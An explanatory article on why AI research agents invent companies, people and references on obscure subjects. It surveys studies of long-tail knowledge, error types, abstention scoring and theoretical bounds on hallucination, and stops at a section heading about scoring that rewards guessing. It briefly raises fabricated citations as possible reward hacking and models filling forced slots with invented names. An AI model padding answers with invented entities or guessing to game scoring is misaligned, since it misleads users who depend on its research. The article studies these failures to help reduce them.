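# Fabricated entities in AI research on obscure subjects

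## What is a fabricated entity, and how does a research agent produce one?

A fabricated entity is a company, person, publication, place or web page that an AI system presents as real although nothing matching it exists. The best-known examples are references to scholarly papers that nobody wrote, but AI systems also put invented firms in market surveys and invented experts in contact lists. Researchers class these errors as hallucination, a loose term for output that is false or lacks support in the system's sources. Invented names deserve separate treatment because they are hard to spot. Readers can often catch a false date because it conflicts with something they already know, but they usually have no such knowledge to help them tell an invented small haulage firm from a real one.

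The risk of fabrication may be higher when a request concerns an obscure subject or excludes the well-known answers. Both would apply if, for example, a food distributor asked an AI research tool to "find 15 refrigerated-transport firms in one country, leaving out the 22 we already know". Evaluators use similar requests. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested company research in six African markets, and one of its queries asked for three cold-chain logistics companies operating in Kenya.

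Suppose the distributor's country has exactly 31 such firms. Excluding the 22 leaves nine, so at least six of the 15 places are forced slots, meaning that no true answer can fill them. The distributor doesn't know this, and no web page gives the total.

### How a language model arrives at a name

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product:

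P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. In pre-training they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. In fine-tuning they adjust the parameters again, so that the output is helpful and follows instructions.

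Now suppose the text so far ends with "one refrigerated-transport firm in the north is". The model might give "Polar" a probability of 0.2, then "vant" 0.1, then "Haulage" 0.5. The probability of "Polarvant Haulage" is their product, 0.01, which is fairly high for a specific name. None of these probabilities measures whether such a company was ever registered. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, also distinguishes predicting plausible continuations from retrieving verified facts. The name will also tend to suit the trade. The model represents tokens as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* explains that words with related meanings have neighbouring vectors. When the subject is refrigerated transport, related words such as "polar", "frost" and "chill" are therefore more likely to appear in the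 name.

Models get many names right without looking anything up, by drawing on parametric memory, which is what a model can reproduce from its parameters alone. It works well for entities that appear thousands of times in the training text, and much less well for the long tail of entities that each appear rarely. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the literature has no single agreed definition of that tail. They start from frequency, which in web text roughly follows a power law, with a small fraction of facts occurring very often and the majority hardly ever. Language, culture, specialism and date then shape which facts end up rare. They also describe how, in training, a model can often score better on a rare fact by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the true name.

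Rare here means seldom mentioned in text. A firm with two hundred lorries may be well known in its region and still belong to the long tail if its only trace online is a directory entry in Portuguese.

The distributor's list of 22 is an exclusion filter, a condition that rules out certain answers. An exclusion filter can also be a description, such as "no well-known firms". Both kinds probably shift the request toward more obscure firms, since the firms the distributor already knows are likely to be the ones with websites, press coverage and large fleets.

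### The agent's loop, and where a false name gets in

A research agent is a language model connected to a search engine and other tools, which it uses to work through a task in many steps. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management (keeping and pruning notes) and answer generation. The agent cycles through these until it has a report. Simpler retrieval systems follow a fixed routine of searching and then answering from the results, while an agent can reword a query, abandon a lead or search again.

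For the distributor's request, the plan might have the agent look for a national transport register, the members of a cold-storage association and some local business directories. A false name can enter here, before the agent has searched for anything, because the same model writes the plan and may include names from parametric memory as leads to follow up. In this example, the plan now includes Polarvant Haulage as a company to look up.

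The agent then searches for the name. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query, and it usually returns something. A search for Polarvant Haulage might return a business in another country whose name starts with "Polar" and one in another trade whose name starts with "Vant". A well-built agent then drops the name, while a worse one treats the resemblance as confirmation that Polarvant Haulage exists.

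Errors can also arise when the agent reads web pages. Many African company websites are out of date or block automated access, according to Gibba and colleagues, and the same is surely true of small firms elsewhere. When a page won't open, the agent has at most a line or two from the search results, and the model can fill the gap with a plausible guess. The agent can also make mistakes when it copies names, towns and web addresses into its notes, such as pairing one directory entry with the web address of the next.

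When the agent writes its report, it may have only seven real hauliers to put under a heading for a list of 15. After it writes the number 8, the most likely next tokens are the name of another haulier, even though it hasn't found an eighth.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 2,790 recorded runs into segments, sorted the segments into eight stages and marked the harmful errors. They found errors in only 2.9% of the retrieval segments, compared with 60.5% of those in which the agent settled on a candidate and 51.8% of those in which it produced the final answer. The gap is partly due to the definition of an error. They counted only mistaken or unsupported judgements that affected the answer, not failed searches or tentative guesses, and such judgements are naturally more common where an agent commits to an answer. The figures also cover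 all kinds of errors, from arithmetic to misread conditions, so they don't estimate how often agents invent names. Still, they suggest that the step to check most closely is the one where the agent turns a lead into an answer.

Many agents consist of several models that pass notes to one another. One summarises pages, another writes up findings, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. In the three systems they examined, the components that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In one system, a component that summarised all the documents returned for a query made mistakes in 62.0%. These figures count missing citations as well as unsupported content. Even so, they suggest fairly clearly that an agent compiling a list of companies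 is least likely to get a name wrong while the name is still attached to the one page it came from.

An agent can also base later steps on a false name. Once Polarvant Haulage is in the notes, the agent may search for a telephone number for it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call this propagation and found it uncommon. In the five systems whose planning they could observe, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions were based on earlier hallucinated content.

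### Four different errors

Suppose the tool returns its 15 rows. Four of them might be wrong in the following ways. All the names are invented, including those of firms that are real in the example.

| Row in the answer | What exists | Error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarvant Haulage, with a town and a web address | No such firm | Fabrication | Look for the firm in records outside the answer |
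| Brennik Cold Haulage, in the capital, 140 lorries | A real firm, in a port town, with 14 lorries | Distortion | Compare each detail with a reliable record |
| Oskerra Road Lines, returned when the agent was looking up Oskerra Reefer Lines | Two separate real firms | Substitution | Compare the firm returned with the firm sought |
| Lumsoe Trailers, with correct details | A real firm that builds refrigerated trailers and carries no freight | Real but does not qualify | Test the firm against every condition in the request |

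A check that catches one of these four can miss the others, even though people often call them all hallucinations and all of them are useless rows to the distributor.

The remedy for fabrication is an existence check, which means searching for the entity in records outside the model's answer. This check is less reliable for obscure entities. Gibba and colleagues note that African company registers are only partly online, so failing to find a firm does not prove that it doesn't exist.

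Brennik Cold Haulage passes the existence check because the firm is real. Only comparing the individual details will show that the town and the fleet are wrong. Scholarly references have the same weakness. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing-education literature, includes an example in which the title and venue belong to a real paper but every listed author is wrong. Anyone who searched only for the title would have accepted the reference.

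Substitution is harder to catch because every detail in the row may be true. The town, the fleet and the website are correct for Oskerra Road Lines. Even a careful comparison with the cited page won't reveal the error, because the page is about that firm. The human annotators recruited by Gibba and colleagues missed this kind of error and marked claims about the wrong company as supported. To find it, the checker has to compare the row with what the agent was looking for.

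The identity and details of Lumsoe Trailers are both right, but the firm doesn't match the request. To catch this, a checker needs each condition of the request, including the list of 22 firms and any former or trading names under which one of them might reappear. Zhan and colleagues call the underlying fault "restriction neglect" and give the example of a job-search agent that ignores the words "full-time".

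Authors draw the borders between these errors differently. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, separates substitution from distortion by whether the entity's identity survives. If it does and only an attribute is wrong, the error is a distortion. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applies a similar test to references, but calls a wrong detail an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work and a fabrication if it points to a different real one. Naboulsi's fabrications therefore include cases that the table above classes as substitutions. *Testing Our Foundations* classes the reference with the wrong authors as hallucinated, although the title still leads to one particular paper, which makes it a distortion under the definitions used here. Rates from such studies are not directly comparable.

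Some entries consist entirely of real parts. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes a tool for checking references, uses the name "Frankenstein" for fabrications that recombine fields from genuine papers. A company entry of this kind would have Brennik's name, Oskerra's address and a third firm's licence number. A workable test is whether the entry as a whole is about a particular real thing. If so, it is a distortion of that thing; otherwise it is a fabrication, even if all its parts are real.

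A student may also cite a real paper, with correct details, for a claim it does not support. This fault falls outside all four because the entity is real and only the claim about it is wrong. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a proposal for screening dissertations, gives such citations a separate level.

### The short list

The tool could also have answered, "Seven firms meet the conditions and are not among your 22. Their register entries follow. I found no others in the transport register or two trade directories, so I have left the remaining eight places empty." This is abstention, which covers declining to answer, leaving a field blank and returning fewer items than requested.

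Two standard measures show what the distributor gains. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the tool returned. The short list has a precision of 7/7, or 100%, and a recall of 7/9, or 78%. Pad it with eight fabricated firms and recall stays at 78%, while precision drops to 7/15, or 47%. The padding buys nothing, and somebody now has to look into 15 firms to find the seven. (Recall is computable here only because the example stipulates that nine firms remain. In real markets an evaluator has to estimate that number.)

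An evaluator can also score the fields a system leaves blank. Gibba and colleagues treat each blank as a prediction that there was nothing to find. Abstention precision is the share of blanks that were right, and abstention recall is the share of unanswerable fields that the system left blank. Both matter because a tool could avoid inventing firms by returning nothing. One agent that Zhan and colleagues tested came close to this, correctly rejecting 80% of the unanswerable questions but getting none of the answerable ones right.

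Abstention also complicates the hallucination rate, the figure most studies report, because its denominator can be all requests or only the answers given. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models over all responses, but it answered only about half the time. Its rate roughly doubles if only the answers it gave are counted.

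## How much do errors rise as a subject gets rarer?

Models give wrong answers about real subjects a good deal more often as those subjects get rarer. In several of the studies below, they do about half as well on obscure subjects as on famous ones. But nearly all of these studies test models on real people, films, rivers and so on, and count an invented name the same as a real but mistaken one. They are therefore good evidence that models retain less from training about obscure subjects, but only indirect evidence of how often models invent something instead. Most of the figures come from models working without a search tool.

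Researchers also have to decide what counts as rare. Developers seldom publish the text they train on, so for most commercial models nobody outside the company can count how often a name occurs in it. The usual substitutes are counts in the published training text of open models, page views on Wikipedia, and the number of links or facts attached to an entity in a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and the relations between them. (Studies of invented references often use citation counts in the same way.)

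### Counting training documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how often facts appear in training text. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of documents. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten such documents existed and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

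Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder. People given the relevant text were most accurate on the rarest questions. Kandpal's team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

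*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment with 100 fictional people. Every person got 40 training sentences, and the researchers varied only how often each person appeared with a particular institution. This was enough to change which answer the models later preferred. The two experiments make it hard to doubt that frequency is a cause of the errors.

Document counts are also an imperfect measure of how rare a fact is. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained the answer, and another 27% had something relevant. Counting mentions of a single entity is even less reliable. When the question entity and the answer entity appeared together fewer than five times, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer tracked accuracy. A company can be mentioned widely on the web while its founding year rarely appears.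 The team also discarded every question with no matching documents, because they thought this was probably a linking error, so their curves leave out the rarest facts.

### Page views

Page views are an easy way to measure a subject's popularity, and they can be used even when a model's training text is secret. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used them to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions drawn from the public knowledge graph Wikidata. GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models tested, got 35% right overall. It got 19% on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, where two much smaller models got 15% and 16%, so greater size helped very little on those questions.

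Popularity and accuracy were less closely linked for individual questions than those averages might suggest. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a right answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and nearer 0.1 for the smallest models. For questions that asked for a country, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity, probably because a model can often guess the country from the sound of a name.

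Page views measure what people look up, not what they write about, and they differ between groups of readers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) compared several popularity measures for rivers, natural disasters and car models. English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters. They concluded that the measures are not interchangeable.

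A bigger problem is that an entity without a Wikipedia article has no page views at all. Braslavski and colleagues found 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, of which 40,914 had an English article and only 17,783 had one that editors had not marked as a stub. They sampled from that last group, because a stub gives a checker almost nothing to check against. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) sampled Wikipedia titles at random in *Beyond Questions*, but required each article to have at least 2,000 characters. In this literature, "tail" usually means obscure among subjects that have an encyclopaedia article, and most of the food distributor's hauliers would be too obscure to have one.

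### Links and facts in a knowledge graph

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. It ranks entities by traffic, such as votes on a film, where those figures were available, and otherwise by density, the number of facts or works that a database records for the entity. Density partly reflects which subjects the database's editors cared about, so a well-known firm in a country with few editors may have almost no entries.

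They then divided each ranking into three tiers (head, torso and tail), each with a third of the total popularity. For film titles, this put 767 in the head and more than 7.5 million in the tail.

Their prompt invited the models to say "unsure", and they reported wrong answers separately from missing ones. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Model and tier | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
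|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2-70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2-70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2-70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4's accuracy halves from head to tail, but its wrong answers fall as a share of all questions because it declines much more often. Among the questions it does answer, the error rate rises from 37% to 46%. Llama 2 gets worse by both measures. Sun and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from fine-tuning, and Badhe and colleagues likewise describe fine-tuning as teaching models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. So a model can know much less about rare subjects without making more false statements about them, provided that it declines when it doesn't know, but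 a request for 15 firms doesn't invite it to say "unsure".

### Steps among the famous

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, measured false statements directly. They sorted the 5,000 entities that occur most often in Wikipedia into ten groups by frequency, then asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce 1,000 of these entities. The hallucination rate was lowest for the most frequent group, which accounted for over 85% of all mentions, and it rose in three distinct steps as frequency fell.

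Those steps don't cover the long tail. Every entity in the test was among the 5,000 most mentioned in Wikipedia, so the steps run from extremely famous to fairly famous. The scoring is also poorly suited to invented entities, because GPT-4 labelled each statement true, false or unknown, and only the false ones counted. Li and colleagues include a book they could find no trace of among their examples of hallucination, and they class it as unverifiable. If GPT-4 had labelled such a title "unknown", it would not have counted towards the rate.

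### Which name comes first

A fact usually joins two entities, and one may be far rarer than the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the order in which a statement names them can affect whether a model accepts it. The open model OLMo 2 13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego.

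To test this at scale, they searched the model family's 11-terabyte training text for every known name of each entity. They expected this to be more accurate than counting mentions in Wikipedia, because encyclopaedic sources typically make up less than 10% of such text. However, the search also counts mentions of other people with the same name. They took about 1,000 married couples in which one partner had over 100,000 mentions and the other at most 1,000. The larger OLMo 2 32B accepted the marriage as true in 71% of cases when the famous partner was named first and in 45% when the obscure partner was. When both partners were famous, it accepted about 67% whichever came first.

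He and colleagues suggest that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, so a model learns the fact mostly in that direction. However, for places that border each other, the order made no significant difference at the rarest level. The score also counts "yes" answers to true statements, so a general tendency to say yes about famous people would raise it too. Still, the result should worry anyone who checks an obscure firm by asking a model about it, because a question that opens with the firm's name puts the obscure name first, the order in which models tend to do worse.

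Errors also depend on which name a question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation and got "DJ", but got "actor" when they used his pseudonym Jack Back. In a preliminary check of paired questions that differed only in the name, 23.7% of the pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. Small spelling changes did less harm than aliases and abbreviations. A firm's popularity score can therefore overstate how well a model knows it under a less familiar trading name.

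### Newer models

Early predictions of how larger models would do on rare subjects now look too pessimistic, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to improve little on rare subjects, and Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They measured whether a model had stored a fact separately from whether it could recall it, which earlier studies had not done. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the fact and had it supply the missing piece. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions about the fact in different wordings and from both directions.

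Gemini 3 Pro did worse on rare facts mostly because it failed to recall facts it had stored. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

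Small models may be a different case. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports where the correct answer ranked among the possible first tokens when a model was confidently wrong. For Mistral-7B, the median rank was sixth on common trivia questions and 42nd on PopQA, whose questions are more obscure.

Newer models can also do fairly well on obscure questions in absolute terms. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a preview of Gemini 3 Pro answered about 90% of a set of long-tail questions correctly in a single trial. It never declined to answer, so the other 10% or so were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got 69% right and 17% wrong, and declined the rest.

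Long answers show a similar rise in errors, although some of it comes from how the answers were checked. Braslavski and colleagues had GPT-5 write about 3,000 rivers, disasters and car models, and compared each statement with the subject's Wikipedia article. For rivers, the article supported 74% of statements in the most popular tier and 50% in the least popular. But obscure rivers tend to have short articles, which may leave out facts that GPT-5 got right. When the team added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, the figures became 66% and 53%, which narrowed the gap from 24 points to 13. Most of that change came from the lower score for the most popular rivers, which suggests that the automatic checker was also making mistakes. River lengths are a cleaner test because each one can be checked against a number. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least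 popular, even though the popular ones are generally longer.

*LLMpedia* (2026) shows that the measured rise in errors depends on whether unverifiable statements count as errors. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopaedia articles, working outward in steps from its starting point to more remote subjects. The share of statements that checkers could confirm fell from 94% at the first step to 56% at the sixth. The share they found false stayed below 2%, while the unverifiable share grew from 4% to 43%. The error share therefore rose about sevenfold, from 6% to 44%, if unverifiable statements are included, but hardly rose if they are not. Statements about an invented company would most likely be classed as unverifiable, since no web page exists to contradict them. A web search found usable evidence on 311 of 433 subjects with no Wikipedia article. The other 122 may be obscure, or some of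 them may not exist, and the share of false statements doesn't show which.

### Can a word count warn of a false answer?

If rarity causes errors, unusual wording in a question might suggest that the answer will be wrong. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a family of models whose training text of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They counted how often short runs of tokens from each question and each answer occur in that text. They then used a score called AUROC to measure how well the counts separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

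On open-domain questions, the counts for the question reached only about 0.6. The model's probabilities for its own answer were a better guide, and adding the counts to them helped a little. With the counts added, a simple classifier improved from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions and from 59% to 73% on another. On the second set, however, a plain cut-off on the probabilities reached 64%, and results varied widely between runs.

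This doesn't contradict the steep curves of Kandpal and colleagues. They averaged over at least 500 questions at each point, which hides the scatter between individual questions, and they counted pairs of entities where Zhang and colleagues counted strings of words. Zhang and colleagues' finding about answers is more useful for understanding invented names. Very common strings in the answers were often wrong, which they put down to memorised or templated phrases. A false company name built from ordinary trade words could therefore look familiar when judged by string frequency.

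### Medical codes, where rarity hardly mattered

The strongest contrary evidence comes from one of the few studies that count nonexistent entities. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested models on SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that gives every concept a numeric code. The list is closed, so anyone can look up whether a code is real. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models returned were not in the current US edition.

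Non-existent codes were slightly more common for rarer concepts, as expected. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of non-existent codes was -0.04, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant effect.

Part of the explanation is probably how Born and colleagues measured frequency. They counted mentions in 100,000 discharge summaries, which shows how often doctors mention a concept, not how often its code appears in training text. The phrases with the most invented codes were mainly abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV, a measure of red blood cell size. Doctors write "MCV" constantly, but presumably very few documents print the SNOMED code next to it. Kandpal and colleagues had found much the same with trivia questions, where a familiar entity helped little if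 it rarely appeared with the answer. Born and colleagues also found slightly more invention for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), which they attribute to general codes being more common in training data.

The outcome is also different, because this correlation counts only non-existent codes as errors. GPT-5.2 gave the right code for 30% of phrases and a non-existent one for 14%, so the other 56% got a real but wrong code, which PopQA or *Head-to-Tail* would count as an error. Frequency could therefore have a large effect on whether the model picks the right code without affecting this correlation. GPT-5.2 also often returned codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary. These were counted as non-existent, although some were real and even fitted the phrase.

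A single error also normally makes a SNOMED code invalid, because the last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, whereas a person's name with one letter wrong usually still identifies the person. Nearly all the malformed codes failed on the check digit. Finally, Born and colleagues describe correlating frequency itself, while Mallen and colleagues used its logarithm. A few very common concepts can dominate a straight-line correlation and hide a trend among the rest.

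Of these explanations, the mismatch between hospital notes and training text seems the most important, though nobody has rerun the test with counts of the codes themselves. If it is right, the distributor should be wary of errors about well-known firms as well as obscure ones. A model might name a large haulier correctly and then invent its registration number, because the number, unlike the name, appears in very little text.

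## Why does a model invent a name instead of saying it does not know?

To invent a registration number for a real haulier, or the haulier itself, a model has to lack the fact and answer anyway. These two failures have largely separate causes. Models lack facts because many facts appear only rarely in training text, and because a network of a given size can hold only a limited number. Whether a model answers anyway depends more on fine-tuning and on how developers score their models, and developers can change whether it does without teaching it anything new.

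### Facts that appear only once

A model can add two numbers it has never seen together because addition follows a rule. But it can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the date a haulier was registered, from the haulier's name, so if it never read the date, it can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a pre-trained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least close to the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

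"Exactly once" may seem odd, since the model has at least seen those facts. The condition comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of registration dates, five about firm A, three about firm B and one each about firms C and D. Take out each statement in turn and check whether the other nine cover the same firm. They do for A and B, but not for C or D, so two statements in ten would have been news to someone who had read all the rest. The next statement from the same source is about as likely to be news, which gives an estimate of 2/10, or 20%. (With ten statements this is very rough, but the error shrinks as the sample grows.)

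Whether missing facts lead to false statements depends on calibration, which means that a predictor's probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration because skewed probabilities predict text less well. If 20% of new statements give dates that the model has never read, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on such dates. Its training text doesn't show which of them are right, and each firm has one right day of the year and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would leave no probability for anything new.

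The simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

false statements ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training statements, and the left side is the share of the model's unprompted statements that are false. For registration dates the third term is about 300/364, or 0.82, so the right side is negative and the bound is useless. The bound works for facts with far more ways to be wrong, such as who ate which sandwich, where, and why.

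Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that does work for dates. It also covers models that answer questions, and training text that includes replies of "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of examples whose question is answered exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose the text has 100 million examples in the same proportions as the ten above, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The error rate is then at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. They also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about 20%, so in this idealised setting s is close to the lowest achievable error rate.

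Their proof rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They take a set of statements, half of them true and half random false ones, and label as valid every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least about twice the share of statements that this procedure mislabels. The procedure can sort correct spellings from incorrect ones well because spelling follows patterns, so models seldom misspell. It does little better than chance on registration dates the model has not read, because they follow no pattern.

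The formula assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about each firm as often as the text mentions it. These assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. A distributor who rules out the well-known firms asks mainly about rarely mentioned ones, so the error rate should be higher. Other assumptions may make the formula overstate errors. It gives each question one right answer, drawn at random, whereas "name a haulier" has many right answers, and real names follow habits of language and trade that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala allow for some of this with a version in which certain unseen statements are more likely than average, up to a fixed factor. *Innovation* (2026), which restates their results, points out that one form of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements,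 though a further assumption about the probabilities removes that problem.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found the predicted relationship in controlled simulations, where the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of once-seen facts. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, which is good evidence that calibration is part of the cause.

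None of this makes hallucination inevitable, despite the title of the 2023 paper. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning also moves models away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore explains how false statements arise in pre-training, but not why they survive the later stages.

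### Facts the model has read but cannot produce

The once-seen bound also does not explain invented references, the best-known fabrications. A published paper is usually listed on its authors' web pages, in their CVs and in several indexes, so few papers should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala concluded that inventing titles is not statistically necessary, and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause.

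In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues show that a model can get facts wrong even after training on them many times. They trained models from scratch on facts from a knowledge graph, each written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. They then gave a model the subject and relation and had it supply the object. Because they controlled all the training text, they knew which facts each model had trained on.

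The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters. When trained longest on the smallest dataset, about 6.5 million facts, it still gave a false object in about 5% of its completions for facts it had seen in training. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest error rate for their size, while developers usually make one or a few. Models of the same size made more errors when trained on more facts. On facts left out of the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

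Part of the 5% error rate on seen facts came from the way models choose words. When a setting called temperature is 1.0, a model picks tokens according to their probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut the error rate from about 5% to about 1.5%. But many questions in the graph had several right answers, such as who wrote a paper. Hron and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and measured recall as the share of the right answers that appeared at least once. At temperature 0 all 16 samples are the same, so recall can't exceed 20% for a paper with five authors. Lowering the temperature raised precision but reduced recall. The distributor faces the same trade-off, because a setting that suppresses false names also suppresses some of the less likely true ones.

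These models were tiny by current standards, and their training text stated each fact in only one way. Ordinary text repeats and rephrases facts, which probably helps. So the 5% isn't an estimate for commercial models, although Gemini 3 Pro also failed to recall many of the rarer facts it had stored.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer an account of why rare facts suffer most. A network represents each concept as a vector, and it has to hold far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The vectors therefore overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. When the network retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of every other concept whose vector overlaps with it:

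retrieved signal = the concept's own signal + interference from the others

Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000, so a larger network has less interference between concepts. Frequent mentions in training strengthen a concept's signal. On this account, a model recalls a small haulier only if the haulier's signal stands out from the interference. A firm mentioned two or three times may have too weak a signal, even though it was in the training data.

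To test the idea, Smith and colleagues had 38 models each list ten scholarly references on 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. They scored each reference on its title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality across 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single model families.

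That is a strong pattern, but it only partly supports the explanation. Smith and colleagues scored the models' output and did not measure their vectors. They call the account "superposition-inspired" and accept that other formulas might also fit the data. The number of publications on a topic reflects both how many separate facts there are to learn and how often the text repeats each one. The score also gives partial credit to a real paper with a wrong year, so it mixes distortion with fabrication. However, they describe the smallest models as producing "template fabrications" where larger ones produce noisy recall, which suggests that a model may distort a reference when the signal is weak and invent one when it is missing.

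Models can also make mistakes about facts they can recall. Each test question in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. It may pick Einstein because text about special relativity often mentions him. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to answer with just a name. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

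Hu and colleagues explain this as a common association outweighing a condition in the question. Their mathematical model assumes that the rest of the question favours neither candidate. This is a strong assumption, so the behavioural results are more convincing than the theorem. In these errors, the language model substitutes one real person for another, which shows that a wrong name doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge.

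### Scoring that rewards a guess

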